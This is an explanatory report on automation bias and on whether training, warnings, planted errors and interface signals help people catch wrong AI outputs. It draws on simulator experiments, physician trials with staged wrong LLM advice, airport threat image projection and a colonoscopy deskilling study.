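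Training that does not eliminate errors can still make them much rarer. Omission errors at the first missed alarm fell from 80% to 18.2%, and commission errors in the experiment with 88 students fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. The review's conclusion does not mean that training has no effect. Two years later, Manzey and colleagues, including one of the review's two authors, wrote that direct experience of failures "may provide an effective countermeasure" to automation bias.

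The review's remark about simple practice also fits these results. The Berlin students who trained with a faultless AFIRA had practised too, but they were the ones who did badly when an alarm first failed to sound. The improvement came specifically from encountering the relevant failure, rather than from practice in general.

Whether it is enough to reduce errors without preventing them all depends on the overseer's role. A welfare office that wants caseworkers to catch more wrong payments could reasonably pay for training that removes most of their commission errors. A hospital that relies on the radiologist as the only protection against a fatal mistake would need more, because even a 4.5% error rate is about one error in 22.

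### How far the results carry

The samples were small. In the experiment with 88 students, the difference between the groups would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level if one more student with experience of failure had followed the last wrong diagnosis. The effect on missed alarms was larger, but it comes from about 20 people. Both experiments came from the same laboratory and used the same simulation, so they don't provide the independent confirmation that a regulator should want.

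Each person met only a few failures. In the 2010 experiment, a single decision determined whether a student counted as successful, so a careful student could have failed through bad luck. Reichenbach and colleagues report how often people accepted a wrong diagnosis but not how often they rejected a correct one, so the data don't rule out that students who had met an early failure could have become more suspicious of everything.

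That is less likely here than it would be in medicine, because anyone who opened the right readings and paid attention could always find the correct answer. A radiologist who checks a doubtful shadow on a scan may still not know whether it is a bleed. More checking would then sometimes lead the radiologist to reject a correct finding, an effect that these experiments were poorly suited to measure.

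Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that automation bias normally develops over months or years, while their participants had only hours. They consider engineering students fairly similar to the people who operate such systems. But the students were paid volunteers in a short experiment who had just completed thorough training, and none of them faced a queue of patients or a manager who wanted faster decisions. The students may therefore have performed better than overseers would at work.

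### What researchers have repeated with AI

The closest recent work with AI borrows the idea of staged failures but does not repeat the Berlin experiments. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) proposes a training exercise in which people debug an AI system, using its explanations to find errors in its advice. The exercise is meant to teach them that both the advice and the explanations can mislead, without making them lose confidence in sound advice. Participants relied on the AI less afterwards, but they were no better at choosing when to rely on it. Stringham and colleagues' lessons on a language model's errors had a similarly limited result.

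One difference from the spacecraft experiments may partly explain these disappointing results. AFIRA had two functions and a short list of possible faults, and its users had learned to diagnose every fault on their own. An AI system can fail in ways that nobody has listed, and its user may have no readings that show whether it is wrong. It is then easier to train people to be suspicious than to teach them what to look for.

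*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) concludes, more optimistically, that there is initial evidence that training and familiarity help. It compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public and finds the West Point group better calibrated in its views of AI and less susceptible to automation bias. But people who apply to a military academy and get in differ from the public in many ways before training, so without random assignment, the comparison can't establish that their education caused the difference. It also did not isolate the effect of practice on failures.

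Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose an exercise closer to AFIRA's missed alarms. In a reliance drill, an organisation tests whether its staff can recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. They use healthcare as the main example and argue that such drills should become standard practice in risk management. They did not run a drill, so the paper can't show whether staff who take part catch more errors afterwards.

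## Trials with professionals who use AI

The engineering students in the Berlin experiments had spent a few hours with one simulated machine. Doctors and teachers have spent years judging the kinds of cases on which AI systems now advise them, and some have also taken courses on AI. Their experience or the courses could help them notice wrong advice. In several recent trials, mostly in medicine, researchers tested this by deliberately giving such professionals wrong AI outputs. The results show fairly clearly how often trained or experienced people follow wrong advice, but much less clearly what effect the training had.

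### Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy course that covered what large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to write prompts for them, and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial's entry rules, reproduced in Find Trial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, required at least ten hours of instruction with hands-on practice.

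Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, conventional reference sources, or both. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. Three graders who didn't know which advice a physician had received scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

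Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received wrong advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. These averages understate the effect of wrong advice because they include the three cases in which the second group received sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the second group scored about 62% on the other three, about 23 points below the first group.

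The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. On the same assumption, wrong advice kept them from the right diagnosis in nearly three cases out of ten. The advice was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Wrong recommendations could mislead only the physicians who read them, so the effect on those physicians was probably larger than the average.

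The trial can't show whether the course worked, because it had no untrained group. If physicians without the course would have lost 28 points to the same wrong advice, the course halved the loss to 14. If they would have lost 14 anyway, it made no difference. If they would have lost only 7, it did harm, perhaps by making physicians more comfortable with the chatbot. The trial's results fit all three cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes the same point and classes the finding as a signal that needs further testing.

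The trial shows that a large bias remained after a course of this kind, so a hospital can't treat the certificate as evidence that its doctors will reject wrong advice. The trial is less informative about failure-exposure training. Learning to evaluate an LLM's output may have involved some wrong answers, but that is different from working through staged errors and being told after each case whether the AI was right.

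### Making good use of good advice

The same group had already tested whether trained physicians benefit from an LLM when nobody tampers with its advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), 60 physicians in Pakistan took AI training that included instruction on LLMs. All of them could then use conventional resources, and a random half also had access to an LLM. Among the 58 who finished, those with the LLM scored 71.4% per case and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

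The researchers conclude that the result shows a critical need for AI education. But again, everyone had taken the training. The two groups differed only in their access to the LLM, so the 27.5-point difference measures the effect of LLM access on trained physicians. The training may have contributed a lot to that effect or nothing.

One could try to fill the gap with an earlier trial that did not test training. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through cases with or without GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and that GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Training looks very valuable when this two-point difference is compared with the 27.5 points in Pakistan. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence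 Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also suggests that LLMs may help more when doctors have AI-literacy training.

However, the physicians in Pakistan scored 42.6% without an LLM, compared with 74% in the earlier trial, so they had much more room to improve. But this doesn't explain the whole difference between the trials. In Pakistan, the LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so access gave them about 70% of the improvement that copying its answers would have given, compared with about one eighth in the earlier trial. The course could be the reason, though the cases and the physicians also differed, and people who find a task hard may rely on advice more, whatever they have learned about AI.

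The same reliance on advice does harm when the advice is wrong. A physician who copied every recommendation would have beaten the average trained physician in the access trial, but would have missed all three altered cases in the trial with wrong advice. A course can therefore make people better at using an AI system without making them better at overseeing it. It is hard to distinguish these skills by testing people only on unaltered outputs from a good system.

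### A signal that points to the doubtful case

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried to reduce the bias without adding more training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians who had all taken AI training each diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers again inserted significant errors into three of the recommendations.

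One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, meant to give them realistic expectations, and a numerical rating, with a traffic-light colour, of how accurate each recommendation was likely to be. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three LLMs from different families. The group that saw the additional information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

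All of these physicians had training, so this trial also can't measure the effect of training. But it does show that trained physicians still had room to improve, and that a change to the screen can produce some of that improvement. This supports the case for fixing the design before paying for more courses.

The traffic light probably matters more than the benchmark figure. A physician who learns that the chatbot is right nine times in ten knows how suspicious to be in general, but not which recommendations are wrong. In signal detection terms, the benchmark figure mostly shifts the response criterion, which is how readily physicians reject advice. A red light adds evidence about a particular case, so it can also improve sensitivity, which is how well they distinguish wrong advice from right. The trial can't confirm this explanation, because the physicians who saw the light also saw the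 benchmark figure.

It is also unclear how much of the harm from wrong advice the signals offset, because nobody in this trial received error-free advice throughout. If wrong advice lowered these physicians' performance by about 14 points, as it did in the earlier group, the signals offset roughly half of that loss. This comparison is rough because both the physicians and the chatbot were different.

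The traffic light is itself an AI output. If all three LLMs share a blind spot, the light will be green on a wrong recommendation, and a physician who relies on it may check less carefully than before. A hospital that used such a light would still need to train its staff to catch AI errors, including cases where the light is wrong.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Under many proposals for better oversight, including several behind the sepsis programme described earlier, people record their own judgement before they see the AI's, on the theory that someone who has already examined the evidence will be harder to mislead. Schlicker and colleagues tested this in their experiment with 48 physicians and a heart-sound AI that got worse over four blocks of recordings.

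The physicians received no training in finding errors. They read an explanation of the two graphs that accompanied each recording and did a practice trial, which they could repeat as often as they liked. Half then classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer and could revise their decision afterwards. The others saw the AI's answer first. Deciding first did not make the physicians better at noticing the AI's decline. Three people in each group mentioned the decline unprompted. When the researchers asked directly, eight of those who had decided first said they had noticed it, compared with ten of the others.

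Deciding first did give the physicians a sound judgement of their own. Their unaided accuracy held steady through all four blocks, even as the AI's accuracy collapsed. They had trouble afterwards, when the AI's answer differed from theirs and they had to work out which was wrong. They had little information to help them, since nobody told them the right answer and the researchers had told them at the start that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. On average, they rated their own skill at listening to hearts as 3 out of 5.

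Many physicians seem to have doubted themselves under these conditions. Physicians' confidence in their first answers had dropped by the third block, while their trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy led physicians to question their own judgement instead of the AI's, but they stress that this explanation is exploratory.

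In the last block, all ten AI answers were wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, the AI agreed with physicians' mistakes and disagreed only when they were right. Every time a physician gave way, a correct classification became an incorrect one. Recording a first opinion makes a disagreement visible, but that does little to help a physician who assumes the AI detected a sound they missed.

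In that last block, the physicians who decided first got fewer recordings right than the others. This doesn't show that deciding first is harmful, because the groups did about equally well over the whole experiment. The researchers also paired each sound in the block with graphs from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong, so they can't separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the wrong advice. The experiment doesn't support the idea that deciding first protects people, at least without feedback.

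Feedback could help. If the physicians had learned after each recording whether their answer or the AI's was correct, those who decided first could have compared their running score with the AI's, and by the third block theirs would have been clearly higher. The study didn't include this feedback, but Schlicker and colleagues recommend testing the procedure again together with dedicated training for the overseer's role.

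The 96% figure is also relevant to the benchmark figure that Qazi's group put on the screen. Such a figure gives people sensible expectations as long as the system performs as it did in testing, but if performance drops, it may make them slower to notice.

### Does it help to warn people?

Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested warnings in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. The participants were students and people recruited online, so the results may not carry over to professionals. But some participants, chosen at random, got no warning, which makes it possible to measure the warning's effect. Qazi's trials didn't allow this kind of comparison for training because they had no untrained group.

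Participants acted as clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. Everyone first practised with feedback and had to get at least five of six pictures right. They then classified 60 pictures with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was correct for 50 pictures and wrong for all ten that had one mix of colours, which in the first experiment was 40% dark and 60% light cells. Participants could have spotted these mistakes by judging for themselves which colour was more common.

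In the first experiment, 175 students learned either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. Their error rates with the AI's help were as follows.

| What participants learned | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors on equally hard pictures when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 5% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
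| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |

Vicente and Matute recommend telling people about an AI's risk of error rather than its accuracy. The evidence for this wording is thin, because students told the AI was "20% wrong" didn't differ significantly from those told it was "80% correct". The difference was clearer between the "20% wrong" group and students told neither, but it emerged only in the second half of the pictures they assessed with the AI's help, as the uninformed students increasingly followed the AI.

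The second experiment, with 198 people, used a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. People who read the warning made errors on about 17% of the pictures the AI got wrong, while people who didn't read it made errors on 30%. On equally hard pictures that the AI got right, both groups made errors about 6% of the time. So the warning helped people reject wrong advice without making them reject more right advice. Masalonis's explanation had a worse result, because it led air traffic controllers to report more false conflicts as well as more real ones.

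The task probably explains much of the success. Participants knew an exact rule, had practised it, and could check every picture by looking at it. They needed only a reminder to look, not training in how to recognise a wrong recommendation. Clinicians reading chest X-rays have no such rule. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, describes research in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable.

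Even in the simple task, people who had both the AI and the warning made more errors than people who worked without the AI, a group added in the third experiment.

The first experiment also suggests that knowing a system's error rate is not enough to catch its errors as they happen. Afterwards, students estimated how often the AI had been wrong, which was about 17% of the time. The uninformed students came closest, with an average estimate of 22%, yet they followed the wrong advice most often.

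The AI's mistakes still affected participants after they stopped using it. The researchers told them that the AI had been disconnected and asked them to classify 25 more pictures alone. In the second experiment, participants who had not read the warning misclassified about 28% of the pictures of the type the AI had misjudged, about twice the rate of those who had read it. They had learned the AI's mistake as if it were part of the rule. This is a reason for trainers to be careful with staged failures, because trainees who work through seeded errors and are never told which outputs were wrong may learn the errors.

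### What expertise protects against

Professional practice is also a kind of training, though not in overseeing AI. The best-known evidence on its value is a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which compared radiologists with different levels of experience but did not test training. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that moderately experienced radiologists rated only 25% correctly, hardly better than inexperienced ones. Any protection that experience gives radiologists against wrong suggestions seems to be partial and to come only after long practice.

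These figures probably overstate the danger in daily work, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a system in clinical use and no patient depended on the answers. But these differences don't easily explain the order of the three groups, and a much smaller study had a similar result.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 15 invented breast-imaging cases to 20 radiology residents, doctors training as specialists. Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. For each case, half of the residents saw an AI estimate of cancer risk that was roughly right, and the rest saw one that was clearly wrong. The residents then recommended what to do next.

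| Residents | Right recommendation, sound AI estimate | Right recommendation, wrong AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First three years | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Fourth and fifth years | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The advanced residents were almost unaffected by the AI's wrong estimates, which seems to contradict the mammography experiment. One likely reason is that Dusunceli Atman and colleagues used written reports that already described the findings, so a resident who knew the rules could see that the findings didn't fit the AI's estimate. Dratsch's radiologists had to find and interpret the abnormality on the image, where even an experienced reader can be unsure. The wrong estimates in the residents' study were also far off, by at least 33 percentage points.

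The junior residents may have lacked the skill to diagnose the cancer cases themselves. When the AI estimate was sound, they recommended the right next step 92% of the time but put only 44% of these cases in the right diagnostic category. They seem to have relied on the AI for the right recommendation, so they had little basis for rejecting its estimate when it was wrong. A course on automation bias would not have taught them to classify a tumour. This supports the order of the sepsis programme, in which trainees first learn to do the task without the alert.

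The researchers could not randomly assign people to be fourth-year residents, so they can't separate the effect of the rotation from the effect of extra years, or from differences between people who started in different years. Each figure for a particular type of case rests on only 25 answers. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, experience made no detectable difference.

Expertise may also help less when the AI fails to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. In the cases that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% of cancers without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that professionals can make the same omission errors as the Berlin students did when their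 alarm failed to sound.

Being good with technology is no substitute for expertise in the task. In Goulas and colleagues' experiment with Greek teachers, the AI label made teachers less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark. This effect was strongest among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree or rated their own technological literacy highly. Among older teachers and those who rated their literacy lower, it was too small to distinguish from zero. The differences between these groups are uncertain because some of the confidence intervals overlap. Teachers' ratings of their own skills also don't show what a training course would do. Still, employers can't assume that the most tech-savvy person will be the best at checking the AI.

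*Augmentation or erosion?* also mentions an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. If people follow wrong advice largely regardless of who gives it, a course about how AI works addresses only part of the cause, and practice in questioning any recommendation might help more.

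### The missing untrained group

The trials differ so much in what they compared that it helps to put them side by side.

| Trial | Training before the test | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice | 20-hour AI-literacy course for everyone | Error-free and partly wrong advice |
| Qazi and colleagues, access to an LLM | AI course with instruction on LLMs for everyone | Working with and without an LLM |
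| Qazi and colleagues, warning signals | AI training for everyone | Advice with and without accuracy signals |
| Schlicker and colleagues | A practice trial for everyone | Deciding before or after seeing the AI's answer |
| Vicente and Matute | Practice on the task for everyone | With and without a warning |
| Goulas and colleagues | None | Wrong marks labelled as human or AI |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | No AI training, different amounts of clinical training | Sound and wrong AI estimates |

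None of these trials randomly assigned professionals to practical training or no training, and none gave them repeated practice on wrong outputs with feedback. Vicente and Matute's study comes closest to a randomised test of instruction, but it used only a few sentences of text and no professionals. Stringham and colleagues' lessons on where a language model fails were closer in content to practical training, but they didn't improve the joint accuracy of people and AI. The trials with professionals therefore neither confirm nor refute the main claim for practical training.

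A trial like Qazi's could settle whether practice helps if it divided the physicians once more. Researchers would randomly assign physicians either to practise on staged errors or to spend the same time on a good explanation of automation bias. Half of each group would then get error-free advice, and the other half partly wrong advice. To measure the benefit of practice, the researchers would calculate how many points lower each group scored with partly wrong advice than with error-free advice, then subtract the practice group's drop from the explanation group's.

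Measuring a difference between two differences takes more people. If scores were equally variable, a trial would need four groups of 44 physicians, or 176 in all, to measure it as precisely as Qazi and colleagues measured their single loss with 44. That may be one reason researchers so often recruit people who have already taken a course.

A training trial could use the simpler design of Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, who gave every resident a mixture of sound and wrong estimates. For each case, some residents saw the sound estimate and others saw the wrong one. With this design, researchers could measure the shares of wrong and right outputs that each physician overrode, and would only need to randomise the training.

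Some suitable training is being developed. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise. The researchers who ran the Greek experiment are developing a course in AI oversight for teachers. One of them, Rigissa Megalokonomou, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong", and that teachers need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong.

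That belief needs a test as well, since a simple warning worked in Vicente and Matute's experiments. The Greek team already has most of what it would need to run one. It could randomly assign some teachers to take the course first and others to read only a warning, then show both groups the same student work with marks from an AI. Some of those marks would have to be correct. Every mark in the 2026 experiment was wrong, so a course that taught teachers to change every mark would have looked very effective.

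## Whether the skill lasts and works on rare errors

Wrong outputs were common in most of these trials. In one, half of the physicians got wrong advice in three of six cases. In the experiments with staged failures, the longest gap between training and test was a week. An overseer at work may have taken a course a year ago and now see one wrong output in a hundred. People tend to miss things they rarely encounter, and skills can fade without use. Regular practice is supposed to help with both problems, but its effect depends on how often people practise and what they practise on.

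### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Radiology researchers raised the concern, and Wolfe and colleagues later demonstrated the effect in general visual search experiments. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), trained radiologists and US airport screeners are also susceptible, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

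This may be because people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner, want stronger evidence before they call something a target, or look less at things that resemble the target.

A good AI tool can make this problem worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and the CT tool flags 90 of these along with 50 healthy scans. The 860 scans it marks clear contain ten bleeds, or about 1.2%. If an update lets the tool catch 98 bleeds, the 852 scans marked clear contain only two, or about 0.2%. The radiologist then has fewer bleeds to miss but may become more likely to miss each one.

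Competing tasks make automation failures harder to notice. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people without pilot training worked on a flight simulation. When participants monitored the engines themselves, they detected over 70% of faults. When automation monitored the engines while they steered and managed fuel, they noticed far fewer of its failures. This decline disappeared when watching the automation was their only task. An employer might therefore help overseers by giving them fewer simultaneous tasks, though Gouraud and colleagues also report that people can't sustain close attention for hours.

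Researchers have tried many ways to make people search more thoroughly for rare targets, and most have failed. Becker and colleagues list several of these attempts. Telling people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at did not help. Splitting the display into two halves didn't reduce people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, and making people wait before they could answer didn't eliminate it. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still did worse when targets were rare. Studies of having two people search have produced conflicting results.

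In another approach, researchers asked people to point to whatever most resembled the target in every display, even if they thought no target was there. This eliminated the prevalence effect, but the effect came back when another team also asked whether the selected item really was a target. An overseer always has to answer that question before overriding an output.

### Planting more targets

Wolfe and colleagues had more success when they interrupted a long search for rare targets with a block in which half the images contained a target. During that block, they told people after each answer whether it was right. People then found more of the rare targets in the rest of the task.

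Becker and colleagues tested whether this also works when the extra targets are scattered through the task. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. The students got no feedback on the 250 ordinary displays, 25 of which contained a T. In one version of the task, half the students also saw 50 planted displays at random points. Each contained a T, which a red circle marked afterwards. The students found more of the ordinary Ts when the task included planted ones, and hardly ever reported a T that wasn't there. Scattering the planted displays worked about as well as Wolfe's single block.

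The planted displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. This increase seems to explain most of the benefit, because a later experiment with 81 students found that planted targets helped even without feedback. However, only students who got feedback also improved at finding a target that appeared in just a fifth of the planted displays. This may be because students missed about 30% of the planted targets when nobody pointed them out, and a target that people never see can't change what they expect.

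This method has a serious limit, because improvement on one kind of target didn't carry over to another. In another experiment, students searched for Ts and Os. Planting only Ts made them better at finding Ts but not Os, and planting only Os had the reverse effect. The more often a target appeared among the planted ones, the more its detection improved. This suggests that planting false alarms would do little to help an overseer catch missed bleeds. The Berlin students showed the same pattern with AFIRA, where practice on missed alarms didn't protect them from a wrong diagnosis.

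Eye tracking helps explain the pattern. Among 32 students, planted targets raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%. The share that students missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, but the share that they looked at and still missed didn't change reliably. Students did not inspect more letters before giving up, but they looked earlier at letters that resembled the target they saw most often. So planting targets helped students look in the right place, but it didn't clearly reduce the "looking but not seeing" that misled some of the Berlin students.

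The experiments were short sessions in which students looked for simple letters, and anyone who noticed a T could identify it. A shadow on a scan can be ambiguous, so making people more suspicious could lead to more false alarms. The experiments also measured performance only while planted targets kept appearing, so they don't show how long the benefit would last once they stopped.

### How airports test screeners during live work

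Airport security has used planted targets for years, under the name threat image projection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many airports use it because real threats are so rare, and that many countries require it. It works as follows:

1. The system takes a stored X-ray image of a threat, such as a gun or a bomb, and projects it onto the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag.
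2. The screener inspects the bag like any other, without knowing that the threat is fictional.
3. If the screener suspects a prohibited item, they press a button.
4. The system immediately tells the screener whether the image contained a fictional threat. If it didn't, the suspicion concerns the real bag, which then needs a further search.
5. The system records the response and calculates what share of the fictional threats each screener catches. In the EU, screeners whose share falls below a set threshold must take additional training.

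The same planted image can train a screener, test them and make threats seem more common. A classroom course can't make threats seem more common once the screener is back at work.

Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that did not. Screeners also said the system made the job more engaging. This is encouraging, but airports that adopt such a system may also improve their staffing or equipment, which could explain some of the improvement. Outsiders can't easily check how well the system works now because the performance data are classified.

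Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate a representative sample of the planted images, and some looked unrealistic because of visual flaws or because the scenario made no sense. A screener who learns to recognise a badly made image can score well without getting better at finding real bombs. A hospital that planted crude errors in its CT tool's output would have the same problem.

The usual score also counts only the fictional threats that screeners catch, not their false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would get a perfect score. Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores, which gives them a reason to press the button whenever they are in doubt.

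### Training screeners outside live work

Screeners also practise on computers away from the checkpoint, and the best evidence for recurrent training comes from this practice. They need it because many objects look very different in X-ray images than in real life. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* concludes from several studies that screeners need initial and recurrent computer-based training to reach and maintain high detection performance. International regulations require both kinds of training.

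In one such study, screeners trained for about 20 minutes a week. Researchers tested them at the start, after three months and after six months, partly to find out whether they could apply what they had learned to threats they had not practised on. The test used guns, knives, improvised explosive devices and other prohibited items.

Research with the same test, funded by Canada's air transport security authority, found that routine training strongly improved detection in all four categories of item. At a European airport, researchers compared two large groups of screeners, one of which had trained for six months, and also found a large effect on detection. Training also affected how long screeners took on each bag, particularly the time they spent on things other than searching. That time plausibly includes working out what an object is, so this kind of training may help people who look at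 a target but fail to recognise it, whom Becker's planted targets didn't help.

These results are stronger evidence for regular practice than anything from the AI trials, because they come from working professionals over months. They also suggest that practice on some weapons helps screeners detect others. But a screener who has studied many knives already knows what an unfamiliar knife is for and roughly how it is shaped. The results don't show that the same screener would notice a kind of threat that nobody had thought to include in the training.

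### From suitcases to AI outputs

An AI system can make errors that don't fit any known category. A language model that drafts a patient's discharge letter might invent an allergy this month and, after an update, start leaving out a drug. The trainer could collect examples of each error only after someone had noticed it. The airport results are therefore a better guide for a stable tool with a few known types of error, such as a CT tool that tends to overlook small bleeds near the skull, than for a general chatbot.

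Feedback is also easier to get at an airport. If a screener is suspicious, a colleague can open the bag within minutes, and the projection system records which threats it has added. When a welfare office wrongly stops a payment, the caseworker who approved the decision may hear about it months later, after an appeal, or never. Someone the office wrongly pays is unlikely to complain. The caseworker therefore can't learn much from daily work, however many cases they handle. Planted cases provide the missing feedback, because the trainer knows from the start which outputs are wrong.

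How easily an employer can plant cases depends on the work. A radiology department can add to the queue an old scan that has a confirmed bleed but is marked clear by the tool. A welfare office can invent a claim, and a company can invent a job applicant. Inventing a patient on a hospital ward is harder because the nurses know who is in each bed, so they would probably have to practise with the sepsis alert in a simulator. That would train them, but it wouldn't make alert failures seem more common during an ordinary shift.

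The tasks also differ. A screener in these studies searches a bag for a threat, while an overseer often has to reject an answer that the AI has already given. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment were accurate on their own but still deferred to the AI. Screening research is more informative about how to keep people good at finding things than about whether they will trust what they find when a machine disagrees.

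### Attention and surprise in the cockpit

Airline pilots are the usual example of people who keep a skill by practising without automation. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, argues that professionals who use AI need "structured practice without the system", just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. One of its examples is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and may gradually lose the feel for what a contract has left out. Such a loss is plausible, but the article gives no data on how much unaided practice would prevent it.

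Gouraud and colleagues likewise note that people who work with automation can lose manual skills, but most of the evidence in their review is about attention. In an experiment by Casner and Schooler, pilots in a simulator followed a series of beacons towards landing while researchers asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation, when they had no task to perform with the system. They tended to spend the free time thinking about unrelated matters rather than planning the rest of the flight.

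Unaided practice may do little about inattention. A radiologist who reads several scans a week without the CT tool may stay able to recognise a bleed and still be thinking about something else when the tool wrongly marks a scan as clear. Planted errors address inattention more directly, because they give the radiologist a reason to expect an error on any scan. A hospital worried about both skill and attention would need both kinds of practice.

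Pilots also have to cope with surprise. Gouraud and colleagues describe a plane crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France, in which the pilots had selected the wrong units for their descent, so the plane came down far more steeply than they expected. Only the selection button, not the main display, showed which unit was in use. The automation had carried out the pilots' setting, so a drill on broken equipment would not have covered this situation.

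If trainees know that a drill is about missed alarms, they can practise responding to a missed alarm but not noticing one, which is the hard part. So it makes sense to vary the failures, mix them with normal cases and not announce them. The trials with professionals who use AI didn't compare such drills with predictable ones, so the size of any benefit for overseers is unknown.

### Does using AI erode the skill?

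Training might also have to compensate for deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after relying on automation. Deskilling would be especially harmful to overseers because they need that ability to judge the AI's work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove growths. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

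Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

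Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, the rate was 22.4% among 648 patients examined with the AI off. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove this drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, which was not clearly different from the rate before the tool arrived.

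The study was observational, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), suggests this extra workload, rather than the AI, may explain the drop. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, so the study can't show whether they were rushing.

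Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random. The earlier and later patients also differed in several ways, and the researchers could not adjust for all the differences. The drop was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. Some of that drop may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of *advanced* adenomas, which are the most dangerous, hardly changed.

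The doctors also may not have lost a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. Such a change in effort or attention could pass much faster than a loss of ability.

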